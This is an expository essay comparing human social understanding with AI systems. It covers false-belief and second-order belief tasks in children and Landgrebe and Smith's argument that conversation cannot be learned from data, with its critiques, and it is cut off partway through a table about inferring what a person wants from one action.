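# How far AI systems fall short of human social understanding: conversation, theory of mind and beliefs about third parties

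## What understanding other people involves, and which machines are compared

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to other people and use them to predict what those people will do. Most of the time, people hardly notice using it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Psychologists have tested children's theory of mind since the early 1980s. Researchers now give many of the same tests to AI systems, but they disagree about what a pass means.

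Theory of mind is one part of social cognition, the set of skills people use to deal with one another. People read emotion from a face or a tone of voice, and intention from a half-finished movement. In conversation they keep track of common ground, which is what the people talking take each other to know and accept. Someone might tell a sister "she's back in hospital" but tell a colleague "my mother is back in hospital" because the common ground is different. Speakers also take turns, which requires judging when the other person is about to stop. And they judge what they can say to whom, since the harm done by a remark about a colleague's salary, for example, can depend on who hears it.

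These skills depend on each other. *Children's Application of Theory of Mind in Reasoning and Language*, by Flobbe, Verbrugge and colleagues, discusses an exchange in which one person asks whether another likes California wines and hears "I like some of them". To conclude that the speaker does not like all of them, the listener has to reason that a speaker who did would have said so. Even adults do not reliably reason about what a speaker has in mind. The paper describes experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar in which a speaker named an object, and the listener could see two objects that fitted the name, one of them hidden from the speaker. Listeners often acted as if the speaker meant the hidden object, although they knew that the speaker was unaware of it.

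### From a chimpanzee to a chocolate bar

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever attributes them can use them to predict behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage who was struggling to get at some bananas. The experimenter paused the tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All her errors fell on a single problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

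Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah saw what the actor wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it, but they considered three other explanations. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, which they could exclude because every object appeared in every scene. She might have completed a familiar sequence, having climbed and reached for things all her life. Or she might have picked what she would have done herself, which requires a grasp of the actor's purpose but not of his knowledge. They conceded that this experiment could not settle which explanation was right. Critics of language models now raise an objection much like the familiar-sequence explanation. When a model answers a question about a character's beliefs, they attribute the answer to memorised patterns in the training data, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language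 Models*.

A better test needed a case in which someone's belief is false. If a man correctly thinks his keys are on the table, an observer who considers only where the keys are can predict his behaviour. If the man is wrong, that observer will predict incorrectly. As Bloom and German (2000) explain the reasoning, somebody who predicts correctly in the second case understands that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action.

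Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a test for children in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes a version in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard. In a false-belief task like this one, a character believes something untrue, and the respondent must say what the character thinks or will do.

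According to the original abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9. Poor memory explains little of this, because the 4- to 6-year-olds who erred had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Wimmer and Perner also continued the story, with the character wanting either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Of the children who had answered the first question correctly, 85% also worked out that he would send his friend to the chocolate's old location and his rival to its new one. His lie would therefore lead the rival to the chocolate, and a child can only work this out by keeping track of what the character believes while he tries to deceive someone else.

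The age trend has held up. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, across countries and many variants of the task. Three-year-olds score below chance because they mostly say that Maxi will look in the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Understanding false belief is one step in a longer sequence. Western children usually grasp first that people want different things, then that they believe different things, that someone can be ignorant, that someone can be mistaken, and last that a person can hide a feeling. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children in China, Japan and Singapore learn about ignorance before differing beliefs, while deaf children with hearing parents follow the Western order but may reach the later steps only in adolescence. The encyclopedia attributes that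 delay to missing out on talk about what other people think and feel. If that is right, people acquire the ability partly through conversation, which bears on what a machine might learn from text.

It is unclear whether much younger children also have this ability. In one well-known experiment, how long 15-month-olds looked depended on whether an actor searched for an object where she should have believed it was. Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?*, updated in October 2026, describes the infant claims as disputed because large replications and a 2019 meta-analysis found weak and inconsistent effects.

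The standard task is also an imperfect measure of whether a child understands belief. Bloom and German point out that a child must follow two characters, work out what one of them could not have seen, and remember both the old and the new location, so a child may fail for reasons that have little to do with belief. A child can also pass without understanding belief. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments in which the psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues added a third box that never held the chocolate. Young children's predictions of where Maxi would look then split evenly between the box where he had left it and the box that had always been empty. They seem to have expected Maxi to go wrong without working out what he believed, which is enough to pass when there are only two boxes.

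### Beliefs about beliefs

The order of a belief is the number of nested beliefs in a question. "Ann thinks the shop is open" is first order, and "Ann thinks Ben thinks the shop is open" is second order. Psychologists could in principle add more layers, but Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four make people uncomfortable.

Perner and Wimmer published the usual second-order test in 1985, and Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015) summarise it in *I Know You Don't Know I Know*. John and Mary want ice cream in the park, and Mary goes home for money. The ice-cream man tells John that he is moving somewhere else. He then meets Mary and tells her too, without John knowing. The test question is where John thinks Mary thinks the ice-cream man is. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move. Mary's own belief is correct, so the only false belief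 in the story is John's belief about what Mary thinks.

Grueneisen and colleagues put success on such tasks at around age 6, but the age depends a good deal on how the experimenter tells the story. Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*, note that children pass the 1985 task at age 7 and a later version, with fewer characters and some feedback, at age 5. They cite pass rates of about 65% at age 7 and 100% by age 11. In *Mental files theory of mind*, the second-order question was only whether Max would say that he knew where his marble was. Children who passed neither the first-order nor the second-order question averaged 51 months, those who passed only the first-order question averaged 67, and those who passed both averaged 74.

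Children's mistakes can also show how far they follow other people's beliefs. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story in which each level of reasoning about beliefs gives a different answer. Murat leaves chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, not noticing that he is watching through the window. Later, when both children are away, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The children in the study were asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is "the drawer", because Ayla doesn't know that Murat saw her. "The toy box" is where Murat believes the chocolate is, and "the TV stand" is where it really is. Among 72 children aged 5 and 6, only 17% of answers were correct, and 65% of the wrong ones were "the toy box". Most of these children could work out what Murat believed,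 but not what Ayla thought he believed.

Psychologists disagree about why some children can handle one layer of belief but not two. These children may lack a new idea, that beliefs can be about other beliefs, or they may just lack the memory and attention to keep a longer story straight. *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind* (Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues, 2026) followed children from age 4 to 7½ and found partial support for both explanations. Theory of mind and general mental control at age 4 both predicted later performance, but some children who did well on the early tasks never mastered the advanced ones, which suggests that something further has to develop. The same two explanations are possible for any machine that handles one layer and fails on two.

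Outside the laboratory, nested beliefs turn up whenever people keep a secret together. Suppose that Dana's friends are planning a surprise party in Dana's own flat, so that she will be the host without knowing it. Leo, one of the guests, heard her say that she was looking forward to Saturday and concluded that she had found out. In fact she was talking about a football match. Leo now has a mistaken third-party belief (a third-party belief is what one person believes about another person's knowledge, beliefs or intentions), and he sees no reason to keep quiet. A friend who wants to save the party has to keep track of:

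- the plan itself, with its time and place
- who knows about it (the guests) and who does not (Dana)
- Leo's belief that Dana knows, and the fact that it is wrong
- where Leo got the idea, and whether he has passed it on to anyone
- what he is likely to do as a result, such as asking Dana when he should turn up
- who is within earshot, and what Dana could work out from an innocent-sounding remark
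- how all of this changes once somebody has put Leo right

Only Leo's belief about Dana resembles the ice-cream question. The rest is keeping records up to date and being tactful, and one slip is enough to reveal the party. *The social dimension of mindreading* describes an adapted version of a test that is close to this case. Peter's mother lies to him about his birthday present to keep it a surprise, he finds the real one in the basement, and his grandmother then asks his mother what Peter thinks he is getting. His mother underestimates what he knows, whereas Leo overestimates what Dana knows.

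### The machines

A scripted assistant is a voice or chat program that matches each request to one of a fixed list of intents and fills in the details that intent needs. The early versions of Siri and Alexa worked largely this way, as do many customer-service bots. If a user asks for a ten-minute timer, the program selects the timer function, picks out the duration and starts the clock. Its designers built it to carry out a set list of tasks, which doesn't require tracking what the user believes, let alone what the user believes about someone else. Its failures to understand people are therefore mainly evidence of what its designers chose to include.

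The self-driving car, by contrast, has to carry people from one place to another without hitting anyone. Sensors locate the other road users, software trained largely on recorded driving estimates where each of them will be a few seconds later, and the car chooses a path. The people it deals with are mostly strangers who are in view for moments and do not talk to it, so it needs only a small part of social cognition, but its mistakes can injure people. It has to judge whether a pedestrian at the kerb means to cross, or whether a cyclist has seen it. When two drivers meet on a narrow street, each may be waiting to see what the other expects, which is close to a second-order belief. Both the car and the scripted assistant are narrow systems, built for one task or domain.

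A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Keller and Eisenmann describe the stages of this training. Developers first train the network on very large amounts of mostly internet text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then train it on examples of instructions to follow and on human raters' preferences between outputs. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Stories, letters and arguments are full of people who misjudge one another, and whatever ability a model has to follow them must have come largely from learning to continue such text, although predicting what people believe was never the stated goal of the first stage. Unlike the narrow systems, a language model will attempt to answer almost any question about people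 that someone can put into words.

### Why the evidence can disagree

The evidence about these machines comes from tests, from their behaviour in the field and from theoretical arguments, and the results can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. A test score is the share of a particular set of questions that a system answered correctly. It does not show how the system reached its answers, as Sarah's photographs and the third box illustrate, or whether the system would use the same ability without being asked.

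Children show how wide that last gap can be. Grueneisen and colleagues describe a competitive game in which players had to outguess an opponent. Hardly any child under 10 showed second-order reasoning in it, though most can answer the ice-cream question years earlier. They then tried a cooperative game with pairs of 6-year-olds, who had to put a ball each into the same box, without talking, to release some sweets. A picture marked one box as the fullest, but the experimenter told the first child that the picture was wrong. The first child's best choice was still the marked box, since the partner would presumably trust the picture. The partner had watched this on a monitor without the first child knowing, and so had to choose the marked box too, because the first child would expect it. About 56% of first children chose the marked box, against 8% in a control condition where they could collect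 the sweets alone. For their partners the figures were 46% and 19%. The cooperative game brought out reasoning that the competitive game had missed in children of much the same age.

A system's behaviour in real use is evidence about the whole system under the conditions it meets, and it may succeed without the ability being studied. A self-driving car that slows down for everyone near a kerb can have a good safety record without estimating who intends to cross. A system can also fail for reasons unrelated to that ability, as when a voice assistant ruins an exchange because it misheard a name.

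A theoretical limit is an argument that no system of a certain kind could do something, however much data or computing power it had, provided that the argument's assumptions hold. Such an argument might be sound even if a system had passed every test so far, because tests sample only a few cases and the argument may cover all of them. It might also rule out perfect performance but still allow performance as good as a person's. A high score therefore refutes a claimed limit only if the limit implied a low score, so those who claim a limit need to say which observable failures it predicts.

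## The argument that conversation cannot be learned from data

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim a limit of this kind. They hold that no computer will ever converse as people do, and that the obstacle is mathematical, so more data and faster hardware will not remove it. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued in four steps:

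1. There can be no mathematical model of the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. Computer programs implement mathematical models, so there can be no program that behaves this way.
3. Artificial general intelligence, meaning machine intelligence as broad as a person's, requires the ability to emulate human dialogue.
4. Therefore there can be no artificial general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them, and most of the dispute is about the first. The first two steps also matter to people who don't care about general intelligence and only want to know whether a machine could understand what people mean.

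Landgrebe and Smith's standard for dialogue requires that a person be able to talk with the machine for any length of time without making a special effort because it is a machine. The machine must do more than react to prompts, and it must speak aloud. It must also see the other person, because gestures and facial expressions change what words mean. Landgrebe and Smith make an exception for routine exchanges, such as booking a haircut or a hotel room, where the same patterns recur often enough for a machine to learn them.

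### Three hurdles

The argument that no model of dialogue is possible is based on three claims: dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, it varies too much for any data set to cover, and much of what people mean never appears in their words.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the trouble with existing models by imagining Mary and Jack seven rounds into a conversation. Mary says something that Jack can only understand by going back to a remark from round three. It reminds him of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind. The answer follows naturally for Jack but baffles Mary. Many standard models of processes in time rely on the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present one. Financiers' models of share prices assume that each change is independent of the past. Dialogue meets neither condition,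 and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can formalise the relation between an utterance and what came before it.

The example combines two difficulties. The first is that Jack's reply depends on round three, which is a problem only for a model that has lost that round. A language model takes the conversation so far as its input, up to some maximum length, so it doesn't need the Markov property. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of such long-range dependence in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of 0s and 1s in which an even number of 1s always separates two 0s. Predicting the next symbol can require counting back any distance to the last 0, but the networks' errors approached the theoretical minimum. The second difficulty is that Jack's reply also depends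 on a memory he has never mentioned, so no listener could have predicted it, and Mary didn't either.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no collection of examples could be large enough to learn conversation from, because conversation varies as much as human culture does. Machine learning works in easier cases such as spam filtering, where people sort their email millions of times, a program fits an equation to those decisions, and the equation then works on similar email. In conversation, even a silence can mean many things, from an invitation to go on to a battle of wills. How long a pause should last depends on whether the setting is a remembrance dinner or a cocktail party, on the speakers' standing, and on whether one of them is looking at his phone. Each combination of words, tone and gesture is rare, and they infer that nobody could gather enough examples of it.

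The number of possible combinations would rule out learning conversation from data only if a learner had to meet every one in advance. Most longer sentences are new to us, and we understand them because the words and constructions are familiar. Only experiments can show whether a network can recombine familiar parts well enough.

The claim about implicit meaning comes closest to theory of mind. When Jack hears Mary, he interprets her, and a transcript records what he says next but not the interpretation. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this link is missing from all possible training data. A recording of Dana's remark about Saturday, in the surprise party example, would not contain the conclusion Leo drew from it. But Leo's friends cannot observe his conclusion either and have to infer it from what he says and does. Landgrebe and Smith note that a speaker often discovers a misunderstanding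 from the other person's reply. Written text also contains a great deal of interpretation that transcripts lack, since novelists tell their readers what a character privately took a remark to mean. The objection does hold for tone of voice and facial expression, which a model trained only on text misses except where a writer describes them.

### The restatement of October 2026

Landgrebe and Smith expanded the argument into a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in 2022. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) kept the core of the argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) based the formal argument mainly on a property called ergodicity.

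A process is ergodic if one long run of it is representative of all the runs there could be. Let X(t) be some quantity at time t. The average of X over time, along a single run, then approaches E[X], the average over all possible runs (the "ensemble"):

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The authors' everyday example of an ergodic process is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the long run. In a non-ergodic process, the time average either never settles or settles on something other than the expected value, E[X]. What an observer sees then depends on how that particular run began and what has happened in it since.

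The argument uses a numerical example from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all possible players, wealth is multiplied each round by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a long-term player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Per round that is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%. A player who starts with £100 and wins 50 rounds out of 100 ends up with about 52p, although the average over all possible players is about £13,000. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of that average, so it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to play.

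The connection with machine learning is through risk, which here means the average size of a system's errors. Training adjusts a function f to make its empirical risk small, that is, its average error on the n examples in the data:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

In a language model, x would be the text so far and y the token that actually came next. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction f(x) was from y. Users care about the true risk, which is the expected loss over everything that might come up:

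R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) is drawn from a distribution D

Empirical risk is a good guide to true risk if the examples are a fair sample from D and D is also what the system meets in use. The training distribution, D₀, is the range of situations the training data came from, with their frequencies, and D₁ is the corresponding range in actual use. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems that keep producing new kinds of behaviour, so D₁ will always include situations that D₀ lacked. They write this as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀. They conclude that no level of performance in training and testing guarantees that a system will do well afterwards.

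### Non-ergodic processes that a network can learn

The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic give both its average result and its typical one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. They may be right, but then their argument depends on the lack of such patterns, and non-ergodicity alone proves little.

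Riechers and colleagues deliberately trained networks on a non-ergodic process. In a small version of their set-up, a bag holds three coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. Someone draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly, and the network has to predict each toss. The average over the bag is 50% heads, but a run with the 75% coin settles at 75%, so a single run need not represent the whole bag. A trained network starts each run with no information about which coin was drawn, and its predictions improve from toss to toss at the rate probability theory gives for an ideal observer. When the bag held more coins and the one drawn was fair, the predictions got worse before they got better, because the first few tosses made the coin look biased. As the number of coins grew very large, the avoidable part of the average error came to halve each time the number of tosses doubled.

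According to the same paper, internet text is non-ergodic in this way. A Harry Potter book and a book about Willy Wonka have different statistics, and once "Mr. Dursley" has appeared in a text, a network can use that to predict the name after the next "Mr." A stranger who starts typing to a language model is a little like a newly drawn coin, because nothing in the training data identifies this person, but the first few messages narrow down the possibilities.

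This result covers only coins from the bag the network was trained on, and Riechers and colleagues leave open what happens with inputs from outside it. Whether a process is ergodic is therefore a separate question from whether training matches use. The three coins are non-ergodic, yet training on them can match use exactly. A developer could also train a system on an ergodic process and then use it on a different one.

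Landgrebe and Smith's argument is strongest when the process is human history, which has happened only once. Text written before a given date cannot contain the slang, scandals and gadgets of the following year, which people will bring up in conversation. In this case D₁ does differ from D₀, and the argument depends on how much harm the difference does.

### No guarantee of success, or certain failure?

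Suppose that a fraction ε of the cases a system meets in use are of kinds that its training data lacked, and that the rest are like the training data. The error rate in use is then

(1 − ε) × (error rate on familiar cases) + ε × (error rate on new cases)

If 5% of cases are new, and the system gets all of those wrong and 2% of the familiar ones, its overall error rate is about 7%. The condition D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀ holds whenever ε is above zero, even if only one case in a billion is new. Any actual failure depends on how often new cases turn up and how badly the system handles them, and the condition implies nothing about either.

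Landgrebe and Smith strengthened their argument in their 2019 paper by pointing out that a machine has to stay accurate for the whole of a conversation. If each turn independently has a 7% chance of going wrong, the chance of twenty turns without a mistake is less than a quarter. A friend guarding a secret may give it away with one mistake. In most conversations, though, people also misunderstand each other and put it right a few turns later, so it is fair to compare the machine with people's own rate of error and repair.

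In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests made of constantly renewed data, which developers keep out of training, will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false. A hundred coin tosses can come out in about 10³⁰ different orders, so almost any new run of that length is absent from the training data, yet the networks of Riechers and colleagues could predict a run well without having seen it before. Read more charitably, the prediction is that machines will fail in new kinds of situation. Testing that would require a definition of what makes a situation new in kind, which the paper does not give.

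Landgrebe and Smith's evidence on this point comes from programming. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set that draws on code that was never public. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the newer tasks are also longer and harder. A drop that large is a good reason to distrust scores on public tests, including published theory-of-mind tests. But a system that could not cope with anything absent from its training data should have scored close to zero. Landgrebe and Smith also cite an audit in which OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would understate a model's ability. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed benchmarks do not prove machine intelligence impossible.

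### People meet new situations too

People learn from a limited past and then face a future that differs from it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence.

In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) doubts that people manage as well as this suggests, and asks in what sense anyone copes with a hurricane or a stock market crash. The best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If using such approximations counts as coping, then a machine can cope too. If it doesn't, people can't cope either and have no advantage over machines. In conversation, too, people rely on rough guesses about one another, which can be wrong, as in Keysar's experiments with the hidden object.

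Landgrebe and Smith could answer that conversation is not like a hurricane, and that people are good at it. That seems right, but it means that someone with one lifetime's experience can handle conversations unlike any they have had before, so the gap between D₀ and D₁ cannot be what makes the task impossible. The difference would have to be something that people have and machines lack. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith named intentions, a body and a lifetime of experience, and added that any entity with real intentions might evolve to converse, given enough time. These proposals are substantial, but they are no longer about the statistics of sampling.

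People keep learning throughout their lives, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. After that, the model can adapt only through the text it is given. It is therefore more likely than a person to become outdated as the world changes, though developers can reduce this risk by supplying recent information or training a new version.

### Could an adequate model exist at all?

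Two replies from mathematics and physics dispute the claim that no model of conversation is possible. The first rests on the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. They show that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy. If good conversation is such a function, from what has been said to what should come next, then some network can approximate it.

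Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections. The theorems guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. They apply to a fixed range of inputs, whereas natural systems change theirs. They also assume a stable function to approximate, but the right thing to say may depend on circumstances that keep changing. The objection about training is correct, and it means the theorems don't prove that conversational machines are achievable. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that networks have the capacity to represent what is needed, so the dispute is now about whether training can find suitable parameters.

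The physical reply uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which Astral Codex Ten's anonymous *Your Book Review* (2023) also raised against the book. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. The brain appears to be such a system, so a computer could simulate a brain, and presumably one that converses.

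Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical. They first answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the brain's equations and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Even a perfect simulation, they say, would reproduce only one run of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. The point about measurement is a strong objection to building a talking machine by copying a brain particle by particle. The point about prediction is weaker, because people hold conversations without a predictive model of their environment, and a simulated person who talked as well as the original would already have the ability that the 2019 argument ruled out.

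In their point about measurement, Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can obtain a model of a complex system's dynamics, though they do not consider the dynamics uncomputable once known. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, had pressed this distinction three years earlier in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He separates an "Epistemic Cannot" (no currently known method can model complex systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (there cannot be such a method). Landgrebe and Smith's book claims the logical kind and gives the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rapaport points out that the book contains no comparable proof about conversation or the brain. It surveys existing methods and finds each inadequate.

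Landgrebe and Smith answer that a suitable new mathematics would have to surpass the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport considers this an appeal to authority. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems they rely on takes the opposite view, calling such systems "algorithmic". In 2023 Rapaport himself thought that ChatGPT only appeared to understand, and that statistical learning would need help from other methods. But he likens their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which ignores rockets.

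Engineers may not need a mathematical theory of conversation to build a machine that can converse. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, found the book's case very convincing overall but observed that engineers can build systems whose behaviour they cannot model, such as programs that rewrite themselves while running. Language models fit this description fairly well. Their developers specified a network and a training procedure rather than equations for dialogue, and they still cannot explain in detail how the resulting model produces its answers.

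A model also doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, wrote that machines can create at best "partial emulations" of the human mind, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Simon distinguished copying a particular thing from producing another of its kind. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will make landfall, but scientists can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, a machine that replaced Jack would have to give Jack's replies, but one that talked to Mary could give any of the many replies a competent person might give.

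### Nothing close to dialogue emulation?

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith could point to the technology of the time to support their theory. They wrote that more than fifty years of attempts, up to and including Siri and Alexa, had produced "nothing close to dialogue emulation." The strongest claims at the time concerned XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with a reported 660 million users. Landgrebe and Smith objected that chatbots of its type gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a conversation went on. They blamed the method, in which a program interprets nothing and copies replies that followed similar inputs in its training data. They also discussed GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which answered only 4.1% of questions correctly on a test with items like "Largest state in the US by land mass?"

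That description was fair in 2019, but it is badly out of date for typed conversation. Language models now routinely answer such questions and stay on topic through long exchanges on almost any subject. In text-only experiments, judges have often mistaken one for a person. Developers achieved this largely by using the method behind GPT-2, predicting the next token, to train bigger networks on far more text. So the faults that Landgrebe and Smith observed were not an inherent result of learning conversation from data, contrary to what they had supposed.

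Their argument against reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to raise a score, has also held up poorly. They claimed that it could not produce convincing dialogue because a conversation, unlike a game of Go, has no winner and so nothing to score. Developers instead used human raters' preferences between outputs, which were good enough to train on. These preferences are an imperfect substitute, because a reply can please a rater without showing any grasp of what the other person meant. The 2026 paper makes a related complaint that public rankings of chatbots measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users.

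Landgrebe and Smith have also changed their descriptions. By 2023 they were saying that a language model's output could be "very convincing" if the question resembled its training data, and warning that on unfamiliar questions it might invent journal articles or entire Swiss valleys. This claim about reliability is much weaker than the claim that no machine could hold a conversation.

Success in typed chat does not meet the standard they set in 2019, which called for speech, sight and more than reacting to prompts. For instance, typed chat does not test their example of the pause. One party can leave for an hour without offending anybody, so a machine can do well without judging whether a silence is an invitation to speak or a sign that the other person is upset.

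## Other arguments that data alone is not enough

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on people being complex systems. Other researchers have argued on different grounds that a machine cannot learn to understand people from recorded data, or could not do so in any feasible amount of time.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked readers to imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. One day A reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.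 The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) makes explicit that the octopus is an analogy for a language model. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means finding the intent paired with it. A system trained only on text is given expressions but never the pairs, so it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions. This matters for theory of mind because an intent is a mental state. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut, but the words don't mention a window.

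*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that this definition rules out understanding in any system that handles only form. No behaviour could then count as evidence that such a system understands. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics of language models treat "understanding" and "meaning" as if each were a single thing. Many people can talk sensibly about elms but couldn't pick one out in a wood, and it seems unhelpful to insist that they either understand the word "elm" or don't.

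The bear example, however, is a prediction about behaviour: that the octopus could not tell A how to fend off a bear with sticks. This was reasonable for an octopus that had read only two people's messages. But a language model has read many accounts of bears, sticks and people in danger, and current models give sensible answers to questions like A's, which GPT-2 did not when Bender and Koller tried it. A learner can apparently become quite good at using words for things it has never encountered, if it reads enough about them.

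One possible reason is that the pattern of relations among words resembles the pattern of relations among things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that systems trained on text, images and sound, as well as recordings of brain activity, arrange concepts in similar ways, and concludes that regularities in text can encode "implicit grounding". Similarly, someone who knows a country can work out which town is which on a map without place names, if the distances are right and the coastline is irregular enough. But how a network arranges concepts is only indirect evidence of whether it can tell what a particular speaker wants.

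The part of the octopus argument that still holds is that words do not contain their own meanings, so a learner needs some way to connect words to intent. Bender and Koller accepted that other data could provide this connection, to the extent that the data represents intents. Many current models are trained on images, and nearly all on people's judgements of their replies, so few still learn from words alone, as the octopus did. Finding out how much a model can learn from text alone requires measurement.

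### What infants start with

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that children learn quickly because they have certain core abilities, or "start-up software", very early. One is intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Another is intuitive psychology. Infants distinguish agents from objects and expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently.

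This matters most in unfamiliar situations. A learner could pick up the rule that a person who moves towards a cup is about to drink. The rule fails when a glass wall is in the way and the person has to walk away from the cup to get around the wall. A learner that starts with the idea of an agent, who has a goal and takes the easiest available route to it, can understand such a detour the first time it sees one.

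Lake and colleagues supported the general point with a video game, Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A network that learned by trial and error still did badly after the equivalent of about 924 hours of play. The human player it was compared with had practised for two hours. People come to the game already knowing what an igloo is and that falling in the water is probably bad.

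The comparison is good evidence that people learn efficiently because of something they bring to the task, but weaker evidence that a machine must have the same thing built in. Lake and colleagues took no position on how much of the start-up software is innate and how much infants learn in their first months. Their argument also doesn't require infants to understand false beliefs, so it isn't weakened by the poor replication of findings that suggested they do.

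Developers of language models have mostly responded to the argument for inborn structure by using more data. A six-year-old has heard perhaps tens of millions of words, while a large model trains on trillions. If evolution gave children their head start, it did so through a very long process of selection on past experience, and a machine might acquire something equivalent from a very large amount of text. Inborn intuitive psychology therefore explains why children need so little data, but it doesn't show that a learner with vastly more data would fail. It does give a reason to expect odd failures where data are scarce.

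### One action, several minds

Even unlimited data about what people do would leave open what they want. Suppose that there are two boxes, one red and one blue, and that one contains chocolate and the other liquorice. Ben opens the red box. At least three different minds would have done the same:

| What Ben wants | What he believes at first | How he chooses | First choice | Choice after watching someone put the chocolate in the red box and the liquorice in the blue |
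|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | The chocolate is in the red box | Opens the box he thinks holds what he wants | Red | Red |
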